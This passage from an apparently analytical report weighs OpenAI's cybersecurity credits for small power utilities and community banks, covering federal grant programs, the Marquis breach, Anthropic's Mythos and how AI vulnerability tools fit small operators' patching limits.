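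Melby stood to benefit from faster payment, as both a recipient and a witness for NRECA, but others also complained about the Department. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, accused energy officials of "senseless delays" that had also held up the program's renewal, according to CyberScoop. Alex Fitzsimmons, who runs the program, did not dispute the need. Route Fifty's *House explores grid cybersecurity boosts amid growing threats* (2026) quotes written testimony in which he called for the Department to "accelerate improvements in cyber readiness" at rural utilities.

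Early in 2026, the Department began notifying public power utilities of new awards and gave the American Public Power Association $2 million to help its members respond to incidents.

The 2021 law also made utilities compete for technical assistance as well as grants. Other federal agencies usually provide such assistance without a competition because it is meant to help organizations that are not yet capable. Competition favors applicants with the staff to write a good application, as it does with the grants open to water utilities.

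### H.R. 7266

The Rural and Municipal Utility Cybersecurity Act, H.R. 7266, would renew the program. Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican from Iowa, and Jennifer McClellan, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced it early in 2026, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on 5 March. The full House passed it by voice vote on 29 June. The bill authorizes $250 million for fiscal years 2027 to 2031 (Congressional Record, *Rural and Municipal Utility Cybersecurity Act*, 2026).

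The bill would let the Department award grants and technical assistance without a competition. This would address Melby's complaint only if the Department used that power, which is optional. The bill sets no deadline for paying utilities that win awards, so it does little about payment delays like Dairyland's.

The Department would have to give priority to utilities that meet any one of three conditions: limited cybersecurity resources, assets critical to the bulk power system, or electrical infrastructure critical to national defense. A well-staffed utility that supplies an important military base could therefore have the same priority as a town with no security staff. Investor-owned companies also qualify if they sell less than 4 million megawatt-hours a year. That amount would supply nearly 400,000 average American homes, so some eligible utilities are much larger than Littleton.

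The original program's authorization ended on 30 September 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and John Hickenlooper have sponsored a companion bill, but the Senate is not known to have passed either version by early December. Like the water bills, H.R. 7266 will expire when this Congress ends in January. Funding would also be less certain than before, because H.R. 7266 would only authorize the spending, whereas in 2021 Congress provided the $250 million along with the program.

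### The public power association's assessments

The American Public Power Association runs a separate Cybersecurity Accelerator Program with Department of Energy funding. The program evaluates a utility's office computers, operational technology and security policies, and utilities that perform well can earn a gold, platinum or diamond designation. According to S&P Global, the association extended the first application period from the end of June to the end of July 2026 to let more utilities take part.

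An evaluation of this kind is a sensible place for a small utility to start. Lawler advises other managers to set aside money for a vulnerability assessment before anything else, because they cannot budget for repairs until they know their risks. But the program is voluntary, and awards for good security may appeal most to utilities that are already secure. A utility with poor results would still need money and people to fix the problems.

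### What OpenAI's credits could add

OpenAI's clearest advantage over the federal program is speed. The company wants recipients to use its $1 billion within six months, while some federal grant winners were still waiting two years after they applied. But there are no public figures on uptake, so it is unclear whether the credits reach small power providers any faster.

The credits could also help with ongoing work that a one-time grant covers badly. Dragos lists an "overwhelming volume of security advisories" among Littleton's problems. A utility could give a model a list of its equipment and ask every week which new warnings apply to it. The model could then draft a message asking the contractor to confirm that each patch was installed. The hackers got in through a flaw that already had a patch, so such a reminder might have helped Littleton more than finding new flaws. It would have worked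 only if the firewall was on the list and somebody followed up with the contractor.

The federal programs can pay for most of what Littleton needed after the break-in. Grants can buy sensors and firewalls, and Melby said cooperatives would also use the grants to hire security staff. Technicians can practice on industrial systems in the Department's courses. Training is the only one of these that OpenAI has promised.

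A newer private program comes closer to that kind of help. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training organization, will offer free software, hardware and training to up to 500 water, power and gas utilities with annual revenue below $100 million. Accenture will also install and configure the tools. The program is worth only 1% of OpenAI's pledge, or about $20,000 per utility if all 500 places are filled, but it includes installation work that a utility with one IT employee would struggle to do.

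A larger cooperative such as Dairyland could make good use of both kinds of support. It has staff who could run OpenAI's tools for the 24 local cooperatives it supplies, and its federal grant, once paid, could cover equipment for 20 of them. A distribution utility without a partner like Dairyland would probably benefit more from a grant or a visiting engineer than from OpenAI's tools, at least until it has a reliable list of its equipment for a model to check.

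## Community and regional banks

Like the small utilities on OpenAI's list, many community banks cannot afford a dedicated security team. Unlike those utilities, they have government examiners who regularly review their security, and most earn profits that can pay for some protection. But they run much of their business on other companies' software, so a bank that learns of a flaw often has to wait for someone else to fix it.

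Regulators define "community bank" differently. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, counts those with up to $30 billion in assets as community banks and most of those with $30 billion to $500 billion as regional or midsize, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). State supervisors set the limit for community banks at $10 billion. OpenAI has not defined either term, so "community and regional banks" could include anything from a one-branch bank to one with $400 billion in assets.

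The United States had 4,336 insured banks and savings institutions at the end of 2025, and about 90%, or 3,900, were community banks, according to the *Quarterly Banking Profile* from the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer. Most community banks are small. Of the 961 banks the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises, 695 have less than $1 billion in assets.

Community banks hold about 11% of US banking assets, but they make 37% of small loans to businesses and 63% of farm loans. These figures come from *State of the System*, a podcast by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents state regulators. Community banks' share of deposits is probably a little above 11%, because small banks get more of their funding from deposits than large banks do.

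### What a local outage or theft does

*Preserving America's Community Banks* (Milhorn, 2025) reports that a community bank is the only bank with a physical presence in a quarter of US counties. If that bank's systems fail for a day, shops may be unable to deposit their takings, an employer may miss payroll and a farmer may have to wait for a loan to buy seed. These problems are serious, but customers with cash or an account elsewhere can manage for a while, and a bank outage is much less likely than a water outage to endanger anyone's health.

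The effects of customer data theft last longer. A bank can replace a stolen card number in days, but a Social Security number is very hard to change, and a thief can use it to borrow from other lenders in the customer's name.

An attack could also damage confidence in small banks generally. Nathan Ross of CSBS recalled on the podcast that after two banks failed in early 2023, many customers with deposits above the insurance limit moved their money from community banks to the largest ones. Hacking did not cause those failures, but a long outage that left customers unsure of their balances might prompt similar withdrawals, leaving community banks with less money to lend.

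### Worry about cyberattacks

In CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), bankers ranked cybersecurity as their top internal risk for the ninth year in a row, ahead of the cost and difficulty of introducing new technology. CSBS did not include the number of respondents in its summary.

The previous edition of the CSBS survey had 268 respondents in 32 states, about 6.5% of community banks. Of these, 58% called cybersecurity "extremely important", a larger share than for any other risk (CSBS, 2025). The banks chose whether to take part, nearly a quarter of the respondents were in Texas, and CSBS did not test how well they represented the industry.

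The trade magazine Bank Director surveyed 257 executives at banks with less than $100 billion in assets in January 2026, according to PCBB (2026), which provides services to community banks. Cybersecurity was a top concern for 92% and fraud for 79%. The share worried about regulation had fallen from 55% to 28% in a year, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported.

Cyber risk was also the most common answer in a survey by the financial technology company IntraFi, named by 29% of respondents, according to National Mortgage News' *Bankers most worried about cybersecurity, economy* (2026). That share is much lower than in Bank Director's survey, probably because Bank Director let people choose several risks and IntraFi asked for one.

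CSI (2026), which sells software to banks, surveyed 252 leaders of financial institutions and found that the leading cyber threat was AI-enhanced social engineering, in which criminals use AI to trick people into giving them access or money. A tool that searches code for flaws would do little to prevent such scams.

### Evidence of a shortfall

These rankings don't show how many security employees the banks have, how much they spend on security or which protections they lack. A banker may rank cyberattacks first despite having an excellent security team, or rank them lower because nobody is in charge of security and the banker doesn't know enough to be worried.

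The evidence that small banks lack resources comes mostly from supervisors' descriptions. Ross said on the CSBS podcast that smaller institutions "probably need the most backup". The host, Kyle Thomas, who also works on bank supervision, added that a small bank cannot afford to dedicate people to one function and must rely on outside vendors. State supervisors' impressions deserve some weight because they examine these banks, but they also lobby for community banks. The OCC has found outdated software and slow patching at the banks it supervises, but does not break down these findings by bank size.

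A rough calculation suggests that the shortage is milder than at water utilities. Suppose a bank earns 1% of its assets a year, somewhat less than the 1.37% the FDIC (2026) reported for the industry in the second quarter of 2026. The table shows how much of those earnings would go to security analysts, ignoring taxes and using the earlier assumption of $120,000 per analyst.

| Bank's assets | Yearly earnings | One analyst | Five analysts |
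|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | 12% | 60% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 2.4% | 12% |
| $30 billion | $300 million | 0.04% | 0.2% |

A bank with $500 million in assets could hire a specialist, though round-the-clock cover would be expensive. The smallest banks would find this harder. A regional bank could pay for the whole team with little effect on its profits, so OpenAI's argument about need hardly applies to it.

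### Regular examinations and binding rules

Banks face much closer security supervision than water utilities do. The OCC fully examines each bank it supervises every 12 to 18 months and assesses its computer systems and cybersecurity each time. Even if every exam were 18 months apart, the OCC would examine about 640 banks a year. The EPA inspected 160 water utilities in a comparable period, out of a much larger total. State regulators, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve supervise state-chartered banks.

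If examiners find a serious problem, they can require the bank's board to correct it and can then check that the board has done so. They can also issue public orders and fines. This gives banks a reason to act on warnings, and small water utilities may not face the same pressure.

Federal rules require every bank to have a security program that protects customer information. A bank must also notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a serious computer incident. Vendors that provide services to banks must warn their bank customers as soon as possible if an incident has seriously disrupted those services for four hours or more, or is likely to.

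The OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve also examine important vendors together and give the reports to the banks that use those vendors. They choose which vendors to examine partly by how critical the services are, how many banks depend on them and how large those banks are. The examinations usually focus on services such as deposits, loans and payments, so a smaller vendor that provides other services may get less attention.

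### Why a bank often cannot repair its software

Suppose that a flaw in the account software a core processor runs for a bank lets one customer see another customer's account. A bank with access to Daybreak would still run into several obstacles:

1. The software normally runs on the core processor's computers. The bank's employees log in to it, but the bank usually has no copy of the source code for a model to examine.
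2. The bank can't simply test the live system instead. The system belongs to the core processor and may hold other banks' data, so the bank needs permission, and OpenAI allows Daybreak only for authorized work.
3. If the bank learns of the flaw anyway, only the core processor can change the code. Many banks share the software, so the core processor has to make sure that a repair for one does not break something for another.
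4. Meanwhile, the bank may be able to switch off the affected feature or watch for suspicious activity. But it can do so only if it knows about the flaw, and the four-hour notification rule covers disruptions, not newly discovered flaws.

Dortch (2026) makes the same point for the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), a trade association, in *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide*. Large banks have their own developers, but community banks "can't solve this by looking only inside their own walls." Dortch recommends that community banks ask their core processors and other vendors how they are responding to the new cyber models and whether they will tell the bank before switching on more AI features.

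The bank still controls its employees' computers, email, passwords and usually its own firewall. It can also choose some settings in the vendor's software, such as how many employees must approve a large transfer. Attackers often get in with deceptive emails or stolen passwords, according to the OCC, so these controls matter a lot. An AI model could help a bank check them, but it would not need the most advanced cyber skills.

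### The Marquis breach

Marquis Software Solutions, a Texas company, handles marketing and compliance work for about 700 banks and credit unions. On 14 August 2025, an intruder entered its network through a SonicWall firewall. The files at risk contained names, Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account details. Marquis told the people affected that the incident was limited to its own systems, which means the banks' defenses could not have stopped it.

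The breach affected at least 80 banks and credit unions, about 11% of Marquis' clients, according to American Banker's *Marquis breach toll rises to 80 banks, 824,000 consumers*. The newspaper counted public disclosures, so the true number may be higher. CU Times' *Breach Affected More Than 670,000, Marquis Software Solutions Reports* (2026) describes a list from Maine officials with 47 credit unions and only 20 banks. Credit unions are not among the groups OpenAI named in September, though they could presumably apply as organizations with limited security resources.

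The number of people affected is less certain. Marquis put it at 672,075 in a filing with the Maine Attorney General's Office, while American Banker had already counted 823,548 from state and company disclosures. *Marquis Data Breach Affects 672,000 Individuals* (Kovacs, 2026) suggests that the higher counts may include some people with accounts at several institutions more than once. Double counting does not easily explain the gap in Maine, where American Banker reported 42,784 affected residents and Marquis' filing lists 96, so the disclosures may not all cover the same people.

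One credit union in Illinois reported that the Marquis breach may have affected 131,070 people, about twice its current membership. Marquis explained in its letter that it could hold information about former customers and people who had only taken part in a transaction with a customer. Banks could reduce the harm from such breaches without AI by sending vendors less data and making them delete old records.

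### How the intruder reached Marquis

There are two accounts of how the intruder got through the firewall. In the first, the intruder used a known SonicWall flaw. Security researchers linked the break-in to Akira, a ransomware group that was exploiting the flaw at the time. Companies had to change their passwords after installing SonicWall's patch, because Akira had probably stolen passwords from firewalls before their owners patched them.

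Marquis gave the second account in February 2026, when it sued SonicWall. It claims a coding change SonicWall made in February 2025 exposed SonicWall's cloud backup service. It says attackers then stole backup files containing firewall settings and login details, and used Marquis' details to enter its network. SonicWall denies a direct connection between its breach and the attack, according to TechRadar's *Marquis confirms data breach, point finger of blame at SonicWall firewall*.

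There was little for a bank to find, even with an excellent model. If Marquis is right, the mistake was made at its supplier, SonicWall, where an AI review might have caught the coding change. Under either account, Marquis might have kept the intruder out by changing its passwords in time. After the attack, it changed the passwords for local accounts and installed software that detects intruders on its computers.

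Marquis was also late to notify the banks and credit unions, doing so on 27 October and 25 November, 74 and 103 days after the break-in. The delay may not have broken the rule on warning banks, because stealing data does not necessarily disrupt a vendor's services. An employee of an Iowa credit union wrote in an email that Marquis had paid a ransom shortly after the attack, but Marquis has not confirmed this.

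By the end of January 2026, people had filed 22 lawsuits against Marquis, and at least 13 credit unions were co-defendants. A New Orleans credit union sued Marquis, partly over the delay.

### The largest banks' head start

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations early access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. JPMorgan Chase was a launch partner. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported that Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also had access. Tearsheet reported that Fifth Third, a regional bank, was invited later, so invitations were not limited to the biggest banks.

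Reuters' account of the results relies mainly on unnamed sources. Mythos found hundreds to thousands of weaknesses that individually ranked as low or moderate, and it was very good at combining several of them into a dangerous attack. Banks had to install some patches within days, when previously they might have waited weeks. Two of the sources expected banks to take systems offline more often as a result.

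The banks needed staff to do this work. Even CrowdStrike, a large security company, spent a weekend working out how to use Mythos before starting to look for flaws. A community bank with a single IT employee would probably struggle to handle hundreds of findings, let alone thousands.

Price was another obstacle for small banks, according to Reuters. Mythos cost $25 for every million tokens it read and $125 for every million it wrote, five times as much as Anthropic's best widely available model. At those rates, a modest review that read 10 million tokens and wrote one million would cost $375. Most banks could afford that, though a large bank's continual testing would cost far more. The bigger problem for small banks seems to be that they lack code to review and people to act on the results.

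The large banks also shared some findings with smaller ones. This could be useful when both use the flawed product, because the small bank gets a specific warning without doing its own search. Findings about JPMorgan's private software would not help a small bank.

### What bank associations asked for

ICBA started lobbying for small banks soon after Mythos appeared. By mid-April it had approached members of Project Glasswing, the Treasury and the White House, and formed a task force of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states, according to ICBA (2026). In June, an executive order told agencies to help community banks get advanced security tools. ICBA's president, Rebeca Romero Rainey, thanked the administration for "adopting elements of our joint AI action plan", according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*.

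ICBA had been in touch with the White House for weeks before the order, and its account plausibly explains how community banks came to be included, although a trade association has reason to exaggerate its influence. If OpenAI took its list of recipients partly from the order, ICBA's lobbying may have mattered more than any comparison of banks with other small organizations.

ICBA has since emphasized vendors as much as direct access. In July it wrote to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, about the board's proposed *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. ICBA said that AI mostly reaches community banks inside products they already buy, often with no choice of model and little information about it. It asked regulators to let small banks place "reasonable reliance" on qualified vendors and independent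 checks, and to accept that a bank might sensibly decide not to use AI.

These positions are compatible, but they suggest that small banks need more than access to a model like Mythos or Daybreak. Gold Eagle, the federal vulnerability clearinghouse, could help by sending patches and details of verified flaws to the companies whose software banks share. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that banks depend heavily on such companies.

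### Rules for a bank that uses Daybreak

Regulators have not written specific rules for small banks that want to use AI security tools. In April 2026 they revised their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The guidance is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). It excludes generative and agentic AI, the kinds Daybreak uses, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). The regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use such AI.

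The ordinary rules on vendors and customer data still apply to a bank that uses Daybreak. OpenAI becomes a vendor, and examiners will expect the bank to assess the risks before signing up and to keep monitoring them. The bank would want to know what data OpenAI stores, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. Small banks have few people for this work, and OpenAI's six-month target could be tight for a bank that has to put the contract before its board.

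A bank that uses a model to investigate a suspicious login might give it records that include customers' names and account numbers. The bank should remove these details first if the model doesn't need them, or make sure that its contract and security program cover their use. Firewall settings are easier to review this way because they contain little or no customer information, although they can contain passwords and would be valuable to an attacker.

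A bank also has to be ready to act on what it finds. If Daybreak produced a list of serious weaknesses and the bank ignored it, examiners could reasonably treat the list as evidence of poor management. That risk might discourage a few banks from looking, but examinations should also make banks more likely than small water utilities to fix what they find.

### Banks or vendors

Credits meant for community banks would generally be better given to the banks' vendors, which have the code and can change it, so one repair can protect hundreds of customers. If a vendor with 700 clients used $70,000 in credits to find and repair a serious flaw, the cost would be $100 per client. Giving each bank $100 in credits instead would buy it a little AI use but no access to the vendor's code.

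The list of eligible applicants in OpenAI's announcement ends with "supporting organizations", which could include vendors, although OpenAI does not define the phrase.

The main objection to subsidizing vendors is that many can pay for their own security. A subsidy to a large core processor might only replace money it would have spent anyway, and regulators already examine the most important vendors. The case for a subsidy is stronger for smaller vendors that hold sensitive data for many institutions but do not run their accounts or payments. Marquis is one such vendor, and it added some fairly ordinary protections only after the attack. OpenAI could also require vendors that receive credits to promise to repair serious flaws by a deadline and warn their clients promptly.

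Some credits would still be useful to banks themselves. A community bank could use a model to check its firewall and employee accounts, or to compare vendors' security reports and draft questions about anything missing. These small jobs would use few credits. Regional banks could use far more because they are more likely to have their own developers and software, but they need a subsidy least.

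## What AI security tools can and cannot do for a small operator

A bank checking its firewall, a cooperative tracking patches and a water utility looking for forgotten modems would all use Daybreak in much the same way. OpenAI divides the work into six steps: inventory, discover, validate, assign, remediate and prove. It developed the method on its own software, for which it has the source code, hundreds of engineers and the means to build test copies. A small operator has few of these advantages, so the tools can do less for it, especially in a plant.

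### The six steps

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, published the same week as the pledge, explains how the company's agents handle each step. The table adapts that account to an operator that buys most of its software.

| Step | What the model does | What it needs | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Combines records into one list of systems | Network, purchase and account records | Whether the list matches what is on site |
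| Discover | Searches code, settings and old reports for weaknesses | Copies of the code or settings | Which systems the model may examine |
| Validate | Removes duplicates and tries to reproduce each weakness | A working copy, separate from the live system | What to do about findings the model can't test |
| Assign | Matches each finding to whoever can fix it | Staff lists and vendor contracts | Unclear cases, and whether the vendor has agreed to act |
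| Remediate | Drafts a repair and tests it | The evidence, the code or settings, and a test copy | Whether and when to install the repair |
| Prove | Repeats the original test after the repair | Access to the repaired system | Whether the service still works |

At OpenAI, agents build the inventory from cloud records, configuration files and lists of which team owns what. A small utility is more likely to have a contractor's drawings, some invoices and an old spreadsheet. A model can still use these. It could, for example, compare the mobile carrier's monthly bill with the equipment list and flag any line that matches no known site. This could uncover modems like the ones the July intruders used, but somebody would have to go and look for them.

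The weaknesses a model can find depend on what it can read. A small operator rarely has source code, but it does have firewall rules, user accounts, software version numbers and the programs in its PLCs. A model could use exported copies of these to spot a former employee's account, a rule that lets in traffic from anywhere, or a controller version listed in a manufacturer's warning. Someone has to decide whether the model may also probe equipment directly, which can be risky because some old controllers stop responding when they receive unexpected traffic.

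In the validation step, the model tries to trigger each weakness in an isolated copy of the system. OpenAI identified 37% of its findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5%. After validation, the false-positive rate was 0.81%, so an engineer can start on a repair without repeating the investigation.

Few plants have a spare copy of their control system to test on. Even OpenAI found that setting up test environments held back validation, and it had to learn to distinguish a finding that did not reproduce from a test that had not run properly. A utility could put a spare PLC on a workbench or ask the manufacturer for a simulator. Otherwise the model can only read the settings and reason about them, which OpenAI doesn't count as validation. Some configuration flaws need no elaborate test. For example, an authorized employee can confirm that a controller has no password.

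Once OpenAI's agents had good ownership records, teams accepted 90.6% of the findings the agents sent them. At a utility with four employees, everybody knows who looks after the office PCs, but a contractor, the manufacturer or both may be responsible for a controller. A model can send them the finding with the evidence. However, OpenAI cautions that "assignment is not acknowledgment", and the utility may have no contract that requires a vendor to respond by a certain date.

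Codex wrote all the patches in OpenAI's security drive, and the company had to undo 0.53% of them. That rate is low, but OpenAI wrote the software and can restore an earlier version itself, while a similar mistake at a treatment plant could stop a pump. Codex also can't rewrite a manufacturer's closed software, so its fixes for a small operator will more often be new firewall rules or settings, with instructions for undoing them.

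The last step is necessary because an approved repair may not be running yet. OpenAI found that some patches its engineers had merged into the code had not reached all its systems. It still describes the check on live systems as "a proposed custom integration", so users would have to build their own. Small operators may find this step easier. If the repair was to take a modem off the internet, a scan from outside can confirm it within minutes. A worker still has to make sure that the pump starts and the alarms reach the control room.

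### Brockman's personal website

When Brockman had ChatGPT check a personal website, it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. Among other things, it changed settings that would have let a stranger forge email from Brockman's address, and removed an insecure version of jQuery, a common piece of website code. It also moved the site off Amazon's servers, which had been receiving requests over an unencrypted connection.

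The website was an unusually easy case. It consists of fixed pages and has one owner, who could approve every change. The model worked through a control panel in Brockman's browser, where he was already authorized to change the settings. A mistake would have kept some readers from opening a blog for a while.

At a treatment plant, the manager may not know the contractor's password for a PLC, and nobody can move the plant to another supplier in an hour. Security changes can also interfere with the work. Closing a modem's connection protects the PLC from intruders but may also cut off the operator who starts the pump from home. The model would need information about that arrangement, which may not be written down anywhere.

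Brockman's result is more relevant to a small operator's office because many utilities and banks have a simple website and their own email domain. Protection against forged email would help a bank worried about scams. ChatGPT also began introducing the new email rules in stages, which reduces the risk of blocking legitimate messages, and a small office could do the same.

### An invented example with 200 findings

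In a hypothetical example, a water utility with four employees scans its office computers, firewall, modems and PLC settings and gets 200 findings. At 15 minutes per finding, sorting them by hand takes 50 hours, more than a working week for one employee. If a model narrows the list to 20, sorting takes five hours.

OpenAI's rates suggest a reduction of roughly this size is possible. Removing 37% of the 200 findings as duplicates would leave 126, and if 19.5% of those were reproducible, about 25 would remain. If the 19.5% applies to all 200, 39 would remain.

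But OpenAI tested its findings on running software, while this utility's model would work mostly from settings and version numbers, so some of the 180 findings the model sets aside could be real. An employee who checked one in ten of them would spend another 4.5 hours, for a total of 9.5 hours. The model would still save about 40 hours.

Of the 20 findings that remain, 12 need an equipment vendor or a shutdown. The staff can start on the other eight immediately by changing passwords, deleting old accounts and tightening firewall rules, which would take 16 hours at two hours each. For the 12, the model can draft emails and suggest which fixes to do first, but the utility has to wait for a technician or for a time when it can safely stop the equipment. After a month, the utility might have fixed the eight but none of the 12.

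The 40-hour saving is a little misleading, because a utility this small might never have sorted the list by hand. In that case, the model has added 25.5 hours of work, and the utility has fixed eight weaknesses it would otherwise have left alone. That is probably time well spent if the eight include a controller that anyone can reach, but not if they are all minor flaws on office PCs.

### Why plant equipment is slow to patch

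A careful utility would patch a PLC that controls a pump in roughly this order:

1. Staff confirm the exact model and software version, which may require a visit to the site.
2. They ask the manufacturer or contractor whether the patch works with the rest of the control system.
3. They save the PLC's program and settings so that they can go back.
4. They choose a time when the tank holds enough water to cover an interruption, and somebody gets ready to run the pump by hand.
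5. They install the patch and restart the PLC, which cannot control the pump in the meantime.
6. They check the sensors, alarms and safety limits before returning the pump to automatic control.

Each step can reveal a problem. For instance, the new software might not communicate with an older operator screen, or only the contractor might have a copy of the program. Downtime for even a small configuration change can interrupt service or break other, older equipment, according to ASIS International (2024), an association of security professionals. A utility could easily wait 40 years before it can feasibly replace an insecure system.

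ASIS International also cites a 2024 SecurityWeek report that found maintenance to be the main source of OT security incidents. Skipping maintenance would not be safer, since unpatched equipment stays open to attack. But an operator who has seen an update stop a pump has good reason to be wary of a long list of urgent fixes, whether it comes from a model or a person.

A model can speed up the first three steps by finding the right manual, comparing version numbers and preparing a checklist, but it can't shorten the restart or fill the tank. It may be more useful for suggesting how to protect the PLC without a patch, by blocking the connection the flaw depends on or putting a gateway in front of the device. Some of the 12 findings in the example might then take someone who understands the network only an afternoon, and the patch could follow at the next shutdown.

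### Too few people to act on findings

The main objection to the program is that small operators have too few people to fix the weaknesses they already have. The Next Web writes that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers." Software that analyzes code and sorts alerts is useful to an organization with someone to read the results, but most eligible organizations don't have such a person.

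People who have the source code also fix flaws more slowly than new ones are found. As of May 2026, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws found by its Mythos model, but only 75 had patches, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Flaws this serious took about two weeks to fix on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond.

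Only 126 of the more than 23,000 findings from Anthropic's Project Glasswing had led to an entry in the public catalog of known flaws, according to VulnCheck (2026), a security firm that tracks which flaws attackers use. An entry doesn't show whether anyone has fixed the flaw, and some of the findings may be false alarms. When VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger after five months, it found many discrepancies, and the published data still covered only a small fraction of the findings.

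The count of 75 patches may understate the progress by May. eWeek noted that the normal 90-day repair period was still at an early stage, and not every patch comes with a public notice. The figures also cover software maintainers, not water or power companies. But a small utility is in a weaker position than a maintainer because it has to wait for someone else's patch and then find time to install it.

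Some large suppliers have responded quickly. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. The extra patches make the products safer but give customers more to install.

The median time to install a patch had already risen from 32 to 43 days, according to Verizon's annual study of data breaches, as summarized by Tenable (2026), a company that sells security software. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of the breaches. These figures are not specific to utilities or small banks, but they suggest that supplying patches faster does not by itself get them installed faster.

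OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* calls for more people than a small operator has. Its six-week plan includes an executive sponsor, a delivery lead, and security, application and platform teams, and it tells leaders to pause lower-priority work to free up staff. OpenAI assigned more than 250 people to its own effort. A utility with four employees can't pause water treatment, and one person might have to fill every role in the plan.

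Many of the weaknesses are also well known already, and identifying them doesn't require an advanced model. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, a report on a pilot project, cites a warning from the US Director of National Intelligence's office about outdated software, poor passwords and control systems on the open internet.

Gus Serino, the control-systems consultant who commented on the July attacks, believed that fixing the exposed systems would take fairly little effort and money. If he is right, a small utility could remove its worst weaknesses without a large security team, using a few hours from someone who can reconfigure a modem without disrupting the pump. A model could help that person use the time well.

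### What ranking and drafting can save

OpenAI accepts part of the objection. In June 2026 it said new Daybreak tools went beyond finding vulnerabilities to automating patches. Brockman calls producing more findings that people have to check an "anti-goal". The best reply to the objection is that the model that finds weaknesses can also rank them, draft repairs and test some of them, so the one available person starts with a short list and instructions.

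Ranking flaws can save a lot of work because attackers exploit very few of those that researchers record. In 2025 they exploited 422 of more than 40,000 newly published flaws, or about 1%, according to VulnCheck figures in CyberScoop. That is about 770 new flaws a week, of which attackers used about eight. At 15 minutes each, checking them all would take about 190 hours a week, and checking only the exploited ones would take about two. A model could compare both the full list and the exploited list with a utility's equipment, and would probably find that most entries concern products the utility doesn't own.

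Flaws that AI discovers do not seem more dangerous than others. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery, about the same rate as for all flaws in the first half of the year. A small operator can therefore give most AI-found flaws the same low priority as other flaws, unless attackers start exploiting them or they affect a system the operator has exposed to the internet.

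Although the percentage is low, 422 exploited flaws in a year is more than one a day. CyberScoop notes that the number of new flaws grows every year. If attackers keep exploiting about the same share, a small operator will have more urgent patches to check for, even if nearly all the new flaws are harmless to it.

The statistics also leave out the kind of weakness that mattered most in July, such as a utility's missing password or exposed modem, because researchers record flaws in products. A model that ranked findings only by known exploitation would put an open controller near the bottom of the list. The ranking should also account for what an intruder could reach from the internet and what the equipment does. The utility has to help with the second, because two identical PLCs look the same in a configuration file even if one runs a fountain and the other feeds chlorine into the water.

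Some evidence suggests that expert help leads to more repairs. In OpenAI's open-source project, human experts help check the findings and develop patches, so maintainers get a proposed repair along with the problem. OpenAI reported about one accepted patch for every four issues, while maintainers had patched about one in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported by May. The comparison is rough because the projects differ and Anthropic's count came early in the repair period, but it suggests that a proposed repair is easier to act on than a report alone.

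*AI Guardrails #4*, an article by West Yost, a consulting firm that works with water utilities, makes a more modest case for the tools. Many small utilities have no security operations center, a team that watches for attacks, so "even imperfect AI-assisted analysis, used thoughtfully" might improve on what they have now. This is plausible, but the article's account of AI security tools relies partly on an answer from Google's Gemini, an AI model, which is weak evidence. The phrase "used thoughtfully" also matters, because a utility without a specialist may not notice when a model is wrong.

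The reply works best for an operator with at least one technically capable employee or contractor who can spare a few hours a week. That person can give the model the right files, question odd results and make the easier repairs. An operator without such a person would get a shorter, clearer list that nobody would read.

### Government guidance on AI in operational technology

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cybersecurity center, wrote joint guidance on AI in OT with other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It mainly covers AI built into a plant's systems, such as a model that predicts when a generator will fail. Although the guidance doesn't focus on scanning tools, much of it applies to a utility that wants to use Daybreak near its pumps or breakers.

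The agencies' firmest warning is that large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. These models can produce plausible but false answers, and the reason is often hard to find. The agencies also want a person involved whenever AI actively controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. So a model could suggest a different pressure limit, but an engineer who knows the pipes should decide whether to use it.

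Operators should first try an AI system on equipment set aside for testing, and connect it to the live plant only after enough testing. They also need a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails. Workers who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and those skills helped several utilities keep water flowing in July.

The agencies prefer arrangements in which the plant network sends data out and the AI system has no permanent way in. For instance, a utility could copy its alarm records and PLC settings to an office computer each night and let the model examine the copies. An intruder who took over the model or its account would then have no direct route to the pumps. The model also could not install repairs, so a worker would have to. This fits Brockman's advice to start with read-only access and let a person make every decision.

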